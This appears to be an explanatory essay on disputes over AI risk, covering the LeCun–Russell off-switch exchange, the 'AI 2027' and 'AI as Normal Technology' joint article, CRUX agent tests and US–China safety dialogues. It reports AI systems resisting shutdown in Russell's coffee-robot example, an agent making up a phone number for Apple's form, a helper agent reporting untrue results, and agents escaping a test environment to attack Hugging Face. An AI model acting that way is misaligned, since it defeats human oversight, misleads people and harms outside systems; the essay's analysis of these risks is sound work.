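LeCun and Bengio have argued about AI risk in public, in a comment thread and on stage. Neither had to give a probability or summarise the other's view. Other scientists who disagree have written an article together, and some have proposed joint experiments. Joint work takes longer than a debate and reaches fewer people, but makes it harder to attack a position the other side doesn't hold.

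### Would a machine resist being switched off?

In September 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. They said that evolution gave humans this drive and that engineers have no need to build it into machines. When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, Bengio asked him to answer an argument by Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Russell then joined the discussion.

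Russell's example was a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It has no survival instinct and no wish for power. But if someone might switch it off on the way and it can prevent this, its best plan for fetching the coffee includes stopping them.

To see why, suppose success is worth 1 to the robot, and there is a probability p that someone will switch it off first. The robot can expect 1 − p if it leaves the switch alone and 1 − c if it disables the switch, where c is the penalty for doing so. It will therefore disable the switch whenever c is smaller than p. In Russell's example, the goal includes no such penalty, so c is zero and even a tiny p is enough.

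LeCun did not dispute the logic, but replied that it would matter only if people were clever enough to build a superintelligent machine and foolish enough to give it such a goal without safeguards. In the calculation, competent designers would make c large. They could also correct the goal when the machine misbehaved, or build a second machine solely to stop the first. He added that the robot has no more reason to stay switched on once it has delivered the coffee.

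Russell argues more broadly, and at length elsewhere, that designers can't list in advance everything they would want to penalise. If p is 1% and the penalty for disabling the switch is 0.05, the robot leaves the switch alone. But it might be able to talk the person into leaving the room, which nobody thought to penalise, and then c is back near zero.

This was a good result for a comment thread. Both men accepted that a badly chosen goal can lead a machine to resist, but they disagreed about whether competent engineers would leave such a goal in a very capable machine. Writing probably helped, since each could quote the other's exact words. But nobody in 2019 had a machine on which to test the question, and LeCun was still making much the same case in 2023. By then Bengio was publicly warning of catastrophe, and he has said that ChatGPT changed his mind.

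### What an audience rewards

In June 2023 LeCun and Bengio took opposite sides in the Munk Debate, a public event in Toronto, on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The audience voted before and after the debate. Bengio and Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, spoke for the motion. LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke against it. LeCun argued that engineers would make AI safe as they developed it, and Mitchell argued that the feared scenarios were speculation.

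Support for the motion fell from 67% of the audience before the debate to 64% afterwards. Under the rules, the side that gains votes wins, so LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed the motion, won even though most of the audience still supported it.

A three-point change is very weak evidence that anyone's argument worked. If one person in ten on each side had switched at random, support would have fallen from 67% to 63.6%, because the larger side has more people to lose. The motion's wording is also a problem because it gives no probability or date. Two people who both put the risk at 1% could vote in opposite ways and both be consistent.

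A debate of this kind rewards speakers for winning over undecided listeners, and a concession rarely does that. If Bengio had said which observation would make him less worried, he would have helped readers understand the dispute, but he would also have given his opponents something to quote in their closing statements. The 2019 thread ended on the distinction between what follows from a bad goal and how likely engineers are to choose one, and a debate audience has little patience for that distinction. Still, the debate let a large public hear both cases from people who knew the subject, which no closed workshop does.

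Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who doubts the extinction scenarios, tried a friendlier format the same month, publishing a recorded conversation with two joint conclusions. The first was that AI scientists should reach a rough consensus on risks, as climate scientists have on climate change, so that governments can make good policy. The second was that reaching this consensus requires a shared view on key technical questions, such as whether AI models understand the world. Hinton and Ng both thought the models do.

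Whether AI understands was a poor starting point for Hinton and Ng, because they already agreed on it and still differed about the danger. The same understanding could make AI seem dangerous to Hinton and useful to Ng. The comparison with climate science was also too optimistic, because climate scientists can measure a process that has been under way for decades, while the dispute about AI is largely over systems that nobody has built. By the end of October, Ng was saying that large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI, and Hinton was replying that he had left Google to speak freely about that threat.

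### A search for near-term disagreements

In July 2025 CSET, a Georgetown research centre that began with a grant from Open Philanthropy, held a closed day-and-a-half workshop on the automation of AI research. The participants came from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. They included Thomas Larsen, a co-author of "AI 2027", and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology" with Arvind Narayanan. Both works had been published that April. "AI 2027" is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become superintelligent.

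Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants with strong opinions fell into two clusters. One expected rapid progress to very advanced systems, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. They often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works, of which the report describes four:

- **Explosion:** AI does a growing share of the research. The boost to productivity rises from perhaps 20% to tenfold and then a thousandfold, and each bottleneck gives way because progress is so fast.
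- **Fizzle:** AI does a growing share here too, but improvements become harder to find and capabilities level off.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI speeds up some tasks, such as writing code, while those it cannot do set the pace for the rest.
- **Expanding pie:** Progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

Amdahl's law comes from computer science and has a simple formula. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

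1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose AI does its share of the research 100 times as fast as people do. If that share is 80%, research as a whole becomes 4.8 times as fast. At 95% it becomes about 17 times as fast, and at 99% about 50 times. Most of the gain therefore comes from automating the last few per cent, and the two clusters disagree about whether AI will ever do that part.

Toner and colleagues found that new evidence may not settle the disagreement, because each group can explain away evidence that doesn't fit its view. If AI models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress blame limited intelligence, while people who expect fast progress blame poor software tools that somebody will soon improve. If AI takes over more research tasks, those who expect fast progress predict further acceleration, while those who expect slow progress reply that companies are automating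 the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, after which progress will stall.

Larsen, Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, spent the workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and wrote that they "were all quite surprised when the effort failed". This is consistent with what Toner and colleagues found, since people with different views of automation can expect much the same for the next few years. It also resembles the result of the 2023 forecasting study, in which even the best shared question about events before 2030 did little to narrow the gap.

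### The joint article

Carlini wrote a draft based on his conversations with both camps at the workshop and elsewhere. Kapoor and Narayanan for one side, and Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland for the other, then rewrote it until everyone accepted it as a statement of their views. Asterisk published the result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in November 2025. The five could change any sentence, unlike people asked to sign a finished open letter, and they used the text and footnotes to record where they read a shared claim differently.

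The article lists eleven points of agreement, roughly half of them forecasts and half policy. The first two depend on the term "strong AGI", which it defines as AI that can learn, adapt, act on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people can do, only faster and more cheaply. The authors agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Until then, they expect that people who lose one task to AI will probably be able to move to another, and that whenever AI takes over part of the research process, something else will hold the process up. They also agree that if strong AGI arrived within the next decade, the world would not be normal at all.

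This is close to true by definition. A system that beats people at learning new tasks would also beat them at the tasks they might otherwise move to. By agreeing on this, the two camps narrowed a vague argument about whether AI is "normal" to the question of whether and when strong AGI will come, on which they still strongly disagree.

| Shared claim | What Kapoor and Narayanan add | What the "AI 2027" authors add |
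|---|---|---|
| AI systems may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Benchmarks are poor measures of real work, and people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years | The gap between benchmarks and real work is smaller, and some tests show how close AI is to automating AI research |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | They do not expect it any time soon | They agree "only barely" |
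| AI will be at least as important as the internet | Its effects will spread gradually, as with earlier general-purpose technologies | Something more important than any earlier technology will follow very quickly |
| Nobody has solved alignment | Other ways of controlling AI will help to manage it | Those controls will fail as AI becomes more superhuman |
| A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | Limits outside the laboratory, such as a lack of real-world data, could prevent one | They expect an explosion once AI automates AI research |

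At the time of the article, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. When they published "AI 2027" seven months earlier, those dates had been 2028, 2031 and 2031 respectively. The three attribute the change to events and to improvements in their forecasting model. The camps had therefore moved slightly closer together, though apparently not because one had persuaded the other.

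Besides disputing the dates, Kapoor and Narayanan think that whether a system counts as AGI depends partly on its surroundings, so even if both camps saw the same system in 2030, they might disagree about whether it was strong AGI. They also think that companies will not produce strong AGI in a laboratory by scaling up language models, because building it would require repeated feedback from use in the real world, which takes time.

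The policy points are more demanding. All five authors want governments to require AI developers to disclose their safety measures, and they want independent audits, stronger whistleblower protection and legal protection for outside researchers. Participants at the CSET workshop, by contrast, had disagreed about how far transparency should be compulsory. The five also agree that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not let current ones control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.

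### How the benchmark forecast has done

The authors thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system, without being adjusted for each test, would beat the best people on every benchmark that the leading companies then cited. They thought it might do so even on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that was not yet out.

By spring 2026 AI was well on the way there. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues reported in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that AI had saturated many prominent benchmarks within two years, leaving its scores little room to rise, and was close to saturating many of their replacements. Anthropic had found that a new model, Mythos Preview, saturated many of the company's own tests. But Humanity's Last Exam, the question-answering test that the joint article had named, was among those not yet saturated.

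Faults in the benchmarks make it harder to tell when AI has beaten the experts. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, after finding that the tests for many of the problems AI systems often failed were rejecting correct answers. SWE-bench's tests can also be too lenient. Kapoor and colleagues note that the people who maintain the software would reject many of the AI solutions that pass.

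Both camps made the forecast, so it would not favour either if it came true. Kapoor and Narayanan had said in advance that high scores would not mean AI could replace software engineers. According to the article's fourth point, a system at the end of 2029 could beat experts on benchmarks and still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably. To make progress on the dispute, the two camps needed evidence about work outside benchmarks.

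### CRUX and the app test

Kapoor and Narayanan started to collect such evidence with CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). CRUX launched with 17 researchers from universities, government, companies and non-profits, and its paper, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), lists 18. The researchers give an AI agent one long task in a realistic setting, let people help with incidental obstacles, and read the agent's logs to see how it succeeded or failed.

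In the first test, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. The researchers were less interested in the programming than in the bureaucracy, which included certificates, compliance forms, a privacy policy and Apple's review. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, a program that lets a model operate a computer for long periods.

The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes for $25. Apple took ten days to approve it. During that time the agent checked the app's status every few minutes, which brought the total cost to about $1,000. Partway through, without any instruction, it changed how it worked and cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

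People intervened five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules or a software crash, and one was the agent's fault, because it could not find login details it had already received. The agent also made up a phone number for Apple's review form when it should have asked for one. Apple's reviewers did not object to the number, or to a sound switch in the app that does nothing. The CRUX team warned Apple four weeks before publishing the result, because spammers might soon submit thousands of apps in the same way.

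Each camp can find support in this result. Someone who expects rapid automation would emphasise that an agent got through a messy official process almost unaided. But the agent also invented a fact to fill in a form, the kind of unpredictable failure that Kapoor and Narayanan expect to slow adoption. Kapoor and colleagues themselves warn that one success shows what an agent can do but is little evidence of how often it would succeed.

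### Can agents do AI research?

The next test addressed the dispute more directly. Toner and colleagues had known of no benchmarks for the two most demanding parts of AI research, having ideas and setting a direction. In summer 2026, for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The papers' original authors then graded what the agents wrote.

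One question was whether developers can split an AI model's "personality" into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for tables of data becomes less accurate because the new data differ from the old. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, additional computing credit, and internet access.

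The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute called the experiments on personality "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal could exist.

The agents handled the engineering well. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents tested those ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data, dropped them and settled for something less interesting. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five.

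A second AI system reviewed the drafts repeatedly, never recommended acceptance, and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later named. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims, when they should have started again. They finished with more than half of the money unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had falsified results to make them look better. Five times a helper agent reported something untrue, but the main agent caught it each time.

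The team repeated the second task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software to check whether OpenClaw or the choice of model had caused the problems. That agent had the opposite budget problem, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. It found better data, but it also ran underpowered experiments and contributed nothing new.

Before the tests, twelve collaborators predicted the results. Their median forecast was a 30% chance of a paper good enough for at least a "weak accept". Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve, but this did not happen. The group was somewhat too optimistic about the research and much too pessimistic about the engineering.

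The rejections are convincing but less independent than they appear. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the CRUX study. Stephan Rabanser was an author of one of the original papers, a reviewer, and a member of the five-person core team that designed the tests. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of that team are known for considering runaway self-improvement unlikely. They have published the reviews, but could not release the full logs for one of the two papers because the original was still private. A fairer test would mix the agents' papers with human ones and send them to experts who did not know which was which.

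Two questions are also a very small sample, and the models have already changed. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, whose abilities in AI research the company had deliberately limited. The team plans to repeat the study with newer systems. The result is best read as describing mid-2026 models using general-purpose software. Those models could do the engineering of a research project but were bad at judging what was worth doing.

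### Is CRUX what the joint article promised?

At the end of the joint article, its authors said that they were continuing to work together on measures that would show early which of their two futures was coming.

CRUX's founders have not presented it as that set of measures, although its name and its participants' differing expectations make it look like a candidate. None of the "AI 2027" authors co-wrote the launch essay, the paper or the study of AI-run research. Kapoor and colleagues thank Kokotajlo for conversations that informed the project and Carlini for feedback on the app test. They cite the Asterisk article only to show that people with opposing views expect AI to saturate benchmarks. CRUX has closer ties to the CSET workshop, since two of the workshop report's lead drafters, Helen Toner and Steve Newman, also belong to CRUX.

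The design does not fit the promise well either. To distinguish between two futures, a test needs a result that the camps predict differently, and CRUX has not published separate predictions from each camp. People who expect strong AGI in the 2030s can still expect agents to write bad papers in 2026. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Kapoor had given the research agents a 10% chance of producing an acceptable paper and Kokotajlo had given them 25%. After the rejections, someone who began undecided between the two men would favour Kapoor by only 55% to 45%, because both had expected failure. An accepted paper would have moved the same person to 71% in Kokotajlo's favour.

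So far, CRUX is a shared experiment among people with varied opinions, but one of the two camps runs it. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan admit that their known position could influence the research, and say they would like "adversarial collaborators" on the core team in future. If Kokotajlo or Larsen helped choose the tasks and both sides published their forecasts beforehand, CRUX could become what the article promised.

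### Progress or avoidance?

Some points in the joint article are unwelcome to each side's natural allies. Many people who regard AI as an ordinary tool would hesitate to treat every system as possibly misaligned, and many who fear superintelligence would hesitate to agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. Both camps also expect the world of early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025, so neither can claim that each disappointing product before then proves it right.

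One of the shared forecasts already looks doubtful. The authors wrote that AI would mostly function as a tool before strong AGI and would not be able to work on its own for long periods. The OpenAI agents that left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 do not fit that description well.

The case for progress is weaker on policy. Both sides already supported transparency, and Kokotajlo was one of the former OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter against suppressing criticism. The two sides deliberately chose measures that make sense whichever side is right. This is a sensible way to find laws that could pass soon, but it leaves out every measure that makes sense only if one side is right, such as stopping companies from fully automating AI research.

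The two camps also see different risks in delay. For Kapoor and Narayanan, little is lost by spending a few years gathering information, but for someone whose median date for strong AGI is 2030, those years may be most of the time available. Toner and colleagues add that clear evidence about the hardest research tasks may appear only shortly before AI can do all of them. If so, an agreement to watch closely and decide later favours the view that there will still be time to act.

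### Why there is so little middle ground

Each camp has explained why it is hard to compromise with the other. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that if strong AGI arrives within a decade, their framework will have failed. In AI as Normal Technology, they describe two possible worlds. In one, researchers can easily remove the remaining obstacles to automated research, and better AI brings dramatic returns. In the other, many obstacles remain, and speeding up some tasks even a hundredfold changes the overall pace only a little. Compromising on the date would not help, because a date between the two forecasts describes neither world.

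"AI 2027" reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. It forecasts that progress will be continuous but will accelerate sharply when AI automates AI research. On this view, the period of half-automated research would be short, so planning for it as a lasting condition makes little sense.

Both accounts leave some room for a slow transition. "AI 2027" allows that AI could stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, especially if AI takes a long time to go from doing most jobs to doing nearly all of them. Kapoor and Narayanan think their framework could remain useful if progress toward strong AGI is gradual, though they consider strong AGI itself too distant to plan for.

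A reader commenting on the Asterisk article described a possible version of such a middle case, in which AI would do 60 to 70% of research tasks, including the programming and the experiments, while people still supplied the ideas. The CRUX agents came close to this. By Amdahl's law, even if AI did 70% of the work instantly, research would be only about 3.3 times as fast, which would be a large change but not an explosion. The reader asked whether the "AI 2027" forecast requires AI to match people in the remaining 30% as well. It would be useful for both camps to give numerical answers to that question before the next experiment.

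Kapoor and Narayanan write that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, meaning that they repeatedly improve themselves without human help. This is a fair test of their thesis, but if their opponents are right, governments would have very little time to act on the result.

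## Meetings between scientists from rival states

A government that considers slowing AI development has to ask whether its rivals would slow down too. Only officials can commit their countries to doing so, and American and Chinese officials have barely discussed AI for long stretches. During those periods, scientists from both countries have met in unofficial (Track 2) talks.

### The Pugwash precedent

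Officials can look weak at home just for agreeing to meet a rival, and anything they suggest may be treated as an offer. A scientist who makes the same suggestion speaks only for herself, so her government can ignore it or adopt it later. She also shares technical methods with her counterparts, so they can work out what is possible before anyone decides what is acceptable.

Physicists from rival states met during the Cold War. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, gathered in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. They were responding to a manifesto that Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell had issued two years earlier. The Pugwash conferences became regular, and in 1995 they shared the Nobel Peace Prize with one of their founders, the physicist Joseph Rotblat.

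The nuclear test ban negotiations show how an idea from such a meeting can reach a government. The Americans wanted inspections on Soviet soil because small underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, while the Soviets regarded inspectors as spies. At a Pugwash conference in London in 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations as a way around this disagreement. In a letter to President Kennedy that December, Nikita Khrushchev offered to accept three such stations. But the two governments could not agree on how many on-site inspections they needed as well, and the 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests.

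Pugwash probably had more effect on missile defence. From 1964 American participants argued that a shield against missiles would only make the other side build more missiles. Their Soviet colleagues at first saw nothing wrong with a defensive weapon. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista credits these discussions with helping to change Soviet thinking before the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. Later historians, including Alison Kraft and Carola Sachse, have paid more attention to how governments on both sides watched the conferences and tried to use them.

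Soviet participants needed official approval to attend, so they were not as independent as American professors. This made them less free to speak, but it also gave them a way to take ideas home to people in power. Much the same applies to Chinese scientists today, most of whom work for state universities or institutes.

### How the International Dialogues on AI Safety work

The closest equivalent for AI is a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Its founders are Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Yao and Zhang both teach at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Like Bengio, Yao has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

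According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the AI safety organisation FAR.AI organised and facilitated the first meeting in October 2023. Its partners were the Ditchley Foundation and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley to which Russell belongs. The Safe AI Forum, which began as a FAR.AI project, now runs the series.

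The first meeting probably took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, which appears in the organisers' list of venues in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* names Bletchley Park instead, possibly through confusion with the British government's AI Safety Summit, which opened there on 1 November. The organisers' list is the better source, and the foundation's name also points to Ditchley.

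The meetings are small and closed, and they include policy specialists and a few executives as well as scientists. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, and the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu both signed the Beijing statement of 2024. The organisers' page of signatories, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists Yao under each of the first three statements and Geoffrey Hinton under the second and third.

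Participants write the statement at the meeting. In London in 2026, they spent three days drafting and signing it (Tsinghua University, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026). They publish only the agreed text and the signatories' names, which protects Chinese and American scientists who make concessions to each other.

### From red lines to cyberattacks

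The five meetings have produced five statements, and the requests have become more specific.

| Meeting | Date and place | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023, Ditchley Park | Coordinated action by governments, registration and independent audits of powerful models, a third of AI research spending for safety |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Five red lines that no AI system should cross |
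| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Agreements on emergency preparedness, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Assurance that advanced systems stay under human control, red lines that states can verify |
| London | First half of 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

Along with a general call for cooperation, the first statement already asked governments to define red lines and to require the shutdown of any system that crossed one, though it didn't say what those lines were. Some of the founders wanted strict rules from the start. In CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, Bengio calls on developers to show that their approach is safe before training and deploying a system, and Russell adds that those who cannot do so "cannot build or deploy their systems".

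In Beijing the participants set out five red lines. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or take steps to increase its own power unduly. None should substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm. Finally, no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other four lines.

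These lines are clearer than most of the principles that AI researchers have signed, but people could still disagree about whether one has been crossed. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they carried out a cyberattack that nobody had ordered. Whether they crossed the Beijing line depends on how much damage counts as serious, and the signatories had named no one to decide. The line on self-improvement has a similar gap. Companies already use AI for much of the programming behind their next models, with a person approving the work, but the line doesn't specify how closely that person must check it for the approval to count.

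The Venice statement dealt with part of this problem. Its signatories described AI safety as a global public good. They asked states to prepare together for an emergency, for example by setting up an international body through which their safety authorities could agree on warning signs and report incidents. They also said that once a model's abilities pass a set threshold, its developer should have to make a convincing case that it is safe. Finally, they asked governments and donors to pay for independent research on ways for one state to verify another's claims about its AI without learning its secrets.

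Without verification, each government would have to trust its rival to respect a red line, so the Venice meeting made the earlier requests more practical by supporting research on verification. Endorsing this research also did not commit anyone to a limit, which probably made agreement easier.

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists misalignment as the subject of the 2025 Shanghai meeting. The participants cited published experiments in which models had deceived their testers. They discussed the red lines again and now asked for ones that states could verify.

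The London statement of 2026 focused on a more immediate danger. Its signatories expect that within a year, people with minimal technical skill and no state backing will have access to some cyberattack capabilities that only states have had. They think biological misuse will soon follow. They want governments to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on the most advanced models and get better at evaluating them. They mention loss of control mainly as a further challenge, for which the cyber threat should serve as a warning.

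This change made agreement easier because Washington and Beijing both lose if a criminal group shuts down a power grid, and neither has to give up a military project or a commercial lead to say so. The forecast is one of the few in these statements that readers will soon be able to check, since its one-year period ends in mid-2027.

### Did the statements influence governments?

Several of the scientists' proposals later appeared in official texts. In May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union declared in Seoul that AI could pose severe risks if it deceived people or replicated without explicit human approval. Their wording was very close to the Beijing meeting's. Two years after the Venice signatories asked for joint emergency preparedness, the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

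*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), a press release on the Venice meeting, quotes a participant as saying that many governments, "including China", had used the statements in making policy. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, also says the Ditchley and Beijing statements "informed" later official negotiations. The participant has an interest in the claim, and "informed" could mean that negotiators copied text from the statements or only that they had copies of them.

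To show that the scientists caused a policy, one would need evidence that others were not already discussing the idea, and preferably an official who remembers getting it from the scientists. The idea in the Seoul wording was already being discussed. Testers and AI companies had been worrying about autonomous replication since at least 2023, so the ministers and the scientists could both have got the idea from them. The Seoul text is also poor evidence of influence on Beijing, because China did not sign it.

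Timing also counts against a strong claim that the meetings influenced China's official position on AI risk. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) draws on a series of official Chinese texts about AI risk, including a July 2023 speech to the UN Security Council in which Ambassador Zhang Jun said that people must be able to pause AI at critical moments. The first IDAIS meeting took place three months later.

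The same publication refers to the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was the most important commitment the two states had made on AI by then, but it doesn't match any of the Beijing red lines, which deal with AI that helps to design weapons. The attacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026 explain the incident channel at least as well as a statement from 2024 does.

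Participants may have had more influence as individuals than through their statements. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned, and Fu Ying spent decades in the foreign ministry. Such people can repeat in an official meeting what they heard in a private one. But they had this access before they attended, so it is hard to say what the dialogues added. Historians of Pugwash could eventually use archives and memoirs, but the equivalent papers on AI will stay closed for years.

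### From informal contacts to official talks

IDAIS is one of several unofficial channels between the United States and China. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. The Financial Times reported that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva for two rounds of confidential talks in 2023. The two governments held one official meeting on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024.

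Informal contacts continued in 2026 before official ones resumed. In March Fynn Heide, who heads the Safe AI Forum, took a delegation to Tsinghua to discuss AI safety with Yao and others. In May Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing to start new talks on the subject. The scientists published their London statement at about the same time.

The official dialogue began in September as part of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports the Chinese commerce ministry's announcement that the two sides had discussed AI during their eighth round of economic consultations. The ministry called this their first AI dialogue, but it was the first only within the trade talks, because the two countries had already met about AI in Geneva in 2024. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who are both responsible for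 economic policy, led the delegations.

Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments announced a continuing dialogue and the incident channel, but they used different names for the dialogue. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) refers to a dialogue on artificial intelligence, while the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed on the term, but the Chinese announcement doesn't use it. The two sides may also mean different things by an "incident".

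Discussing the talks on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to keep human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Since 2023 the scientists had been asking for safety checks before release, but they wanted governments to require them, while Bessent spoke only of comparing methods.

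The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Xi asked for more coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump said the United States would not permit any "globalist" regulation. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes an understanding that no major military operation should start without human involvement.

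This goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is much less firm. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the summit includes it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer who has ten seconds to approve each target on a list still counts as "involved" in the decision. Liao also noted a lack of concrete scenarios for how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Scientists and military experts from both countries could develop such scenarios without waiting for their governments.

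The next official round, again within the trade mechanism, was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear from press coverage whether the meeting took place. Three days before that date, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

Attaching AI to the trade talks gave the governments a forum that meets regularly. But AI safety is now discussed alongside tariffs, minerals and chips, and either side could withhold cooperation on AI safety to get something else. The announcements also do not give scientists a role. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that experts at a Brookings discussion in October were still looking for practical ways to hold an AI dialogue.

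### Do the participants already agree?

The IDAIS meetings bring together scientists from different countries, but it is less clear that those scientists disagree about AI risk. All four founders co-wrote a paper on managing extreme AI risks that appeared as a preprint in October 2023, the month of the first meeting, so they agreed on the main question before the meetings could have influenced them. Prominent sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng did not sign the Beijing statement.

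One reply is that IDAIS addresses a different disagreement. Many Americans who oppose a slowdown argue that China would never join one. It is harder to claim that nobody in China takes the danger seriously when leading Chinese scientists, including a former vice-minister, sign a text on red lines in Beijing. Because these scientists depend on the state, their signatures also suggest that the authorities at least tolerate the position, though they do not show that China's leaders would accept a limit on Chinese companies.

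The comparison with Pugwash strengthens the objection. Pugwash participants also agreed about the overall danger, but the Americans and the Soviets argued for years about missile defence and inspections. An equivalent dispute about AI would divide participants by nationality, such as whether China could accept foreign inspectors in its data centres, or whether the United States would relax its limits on chips in return. The published statements do not address such questions, and outsiders cannot know whether the participants argue about them in private.

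Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, drew up best practices for these meetings from research on Track 2 diplomacy and from their own experience. They judge a dialogue by how far it reduces large-scale risks from advanced AI, which assumes that those risks are large. That is a reasonable aim for people who are already worried, but a meeting meant to test whether the worry is justified would need sceptics from both countries.

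### Containment or cover for a rival?

Each side can suspect that the other uses safety talks for its own advantage. A Chinese official may see the talks as a way to preserve an American lead. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese users rent in foreign data centres. After the summit, Bessent said American companies had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

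Western calls for restraint can add to the same suspicion. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for stricter controls on chip exports to China, and in September 2026 he called for slower AI development. A Chinese reader of both proposals could conclude that he wants everyone to slow down once the United States is safely ahead.

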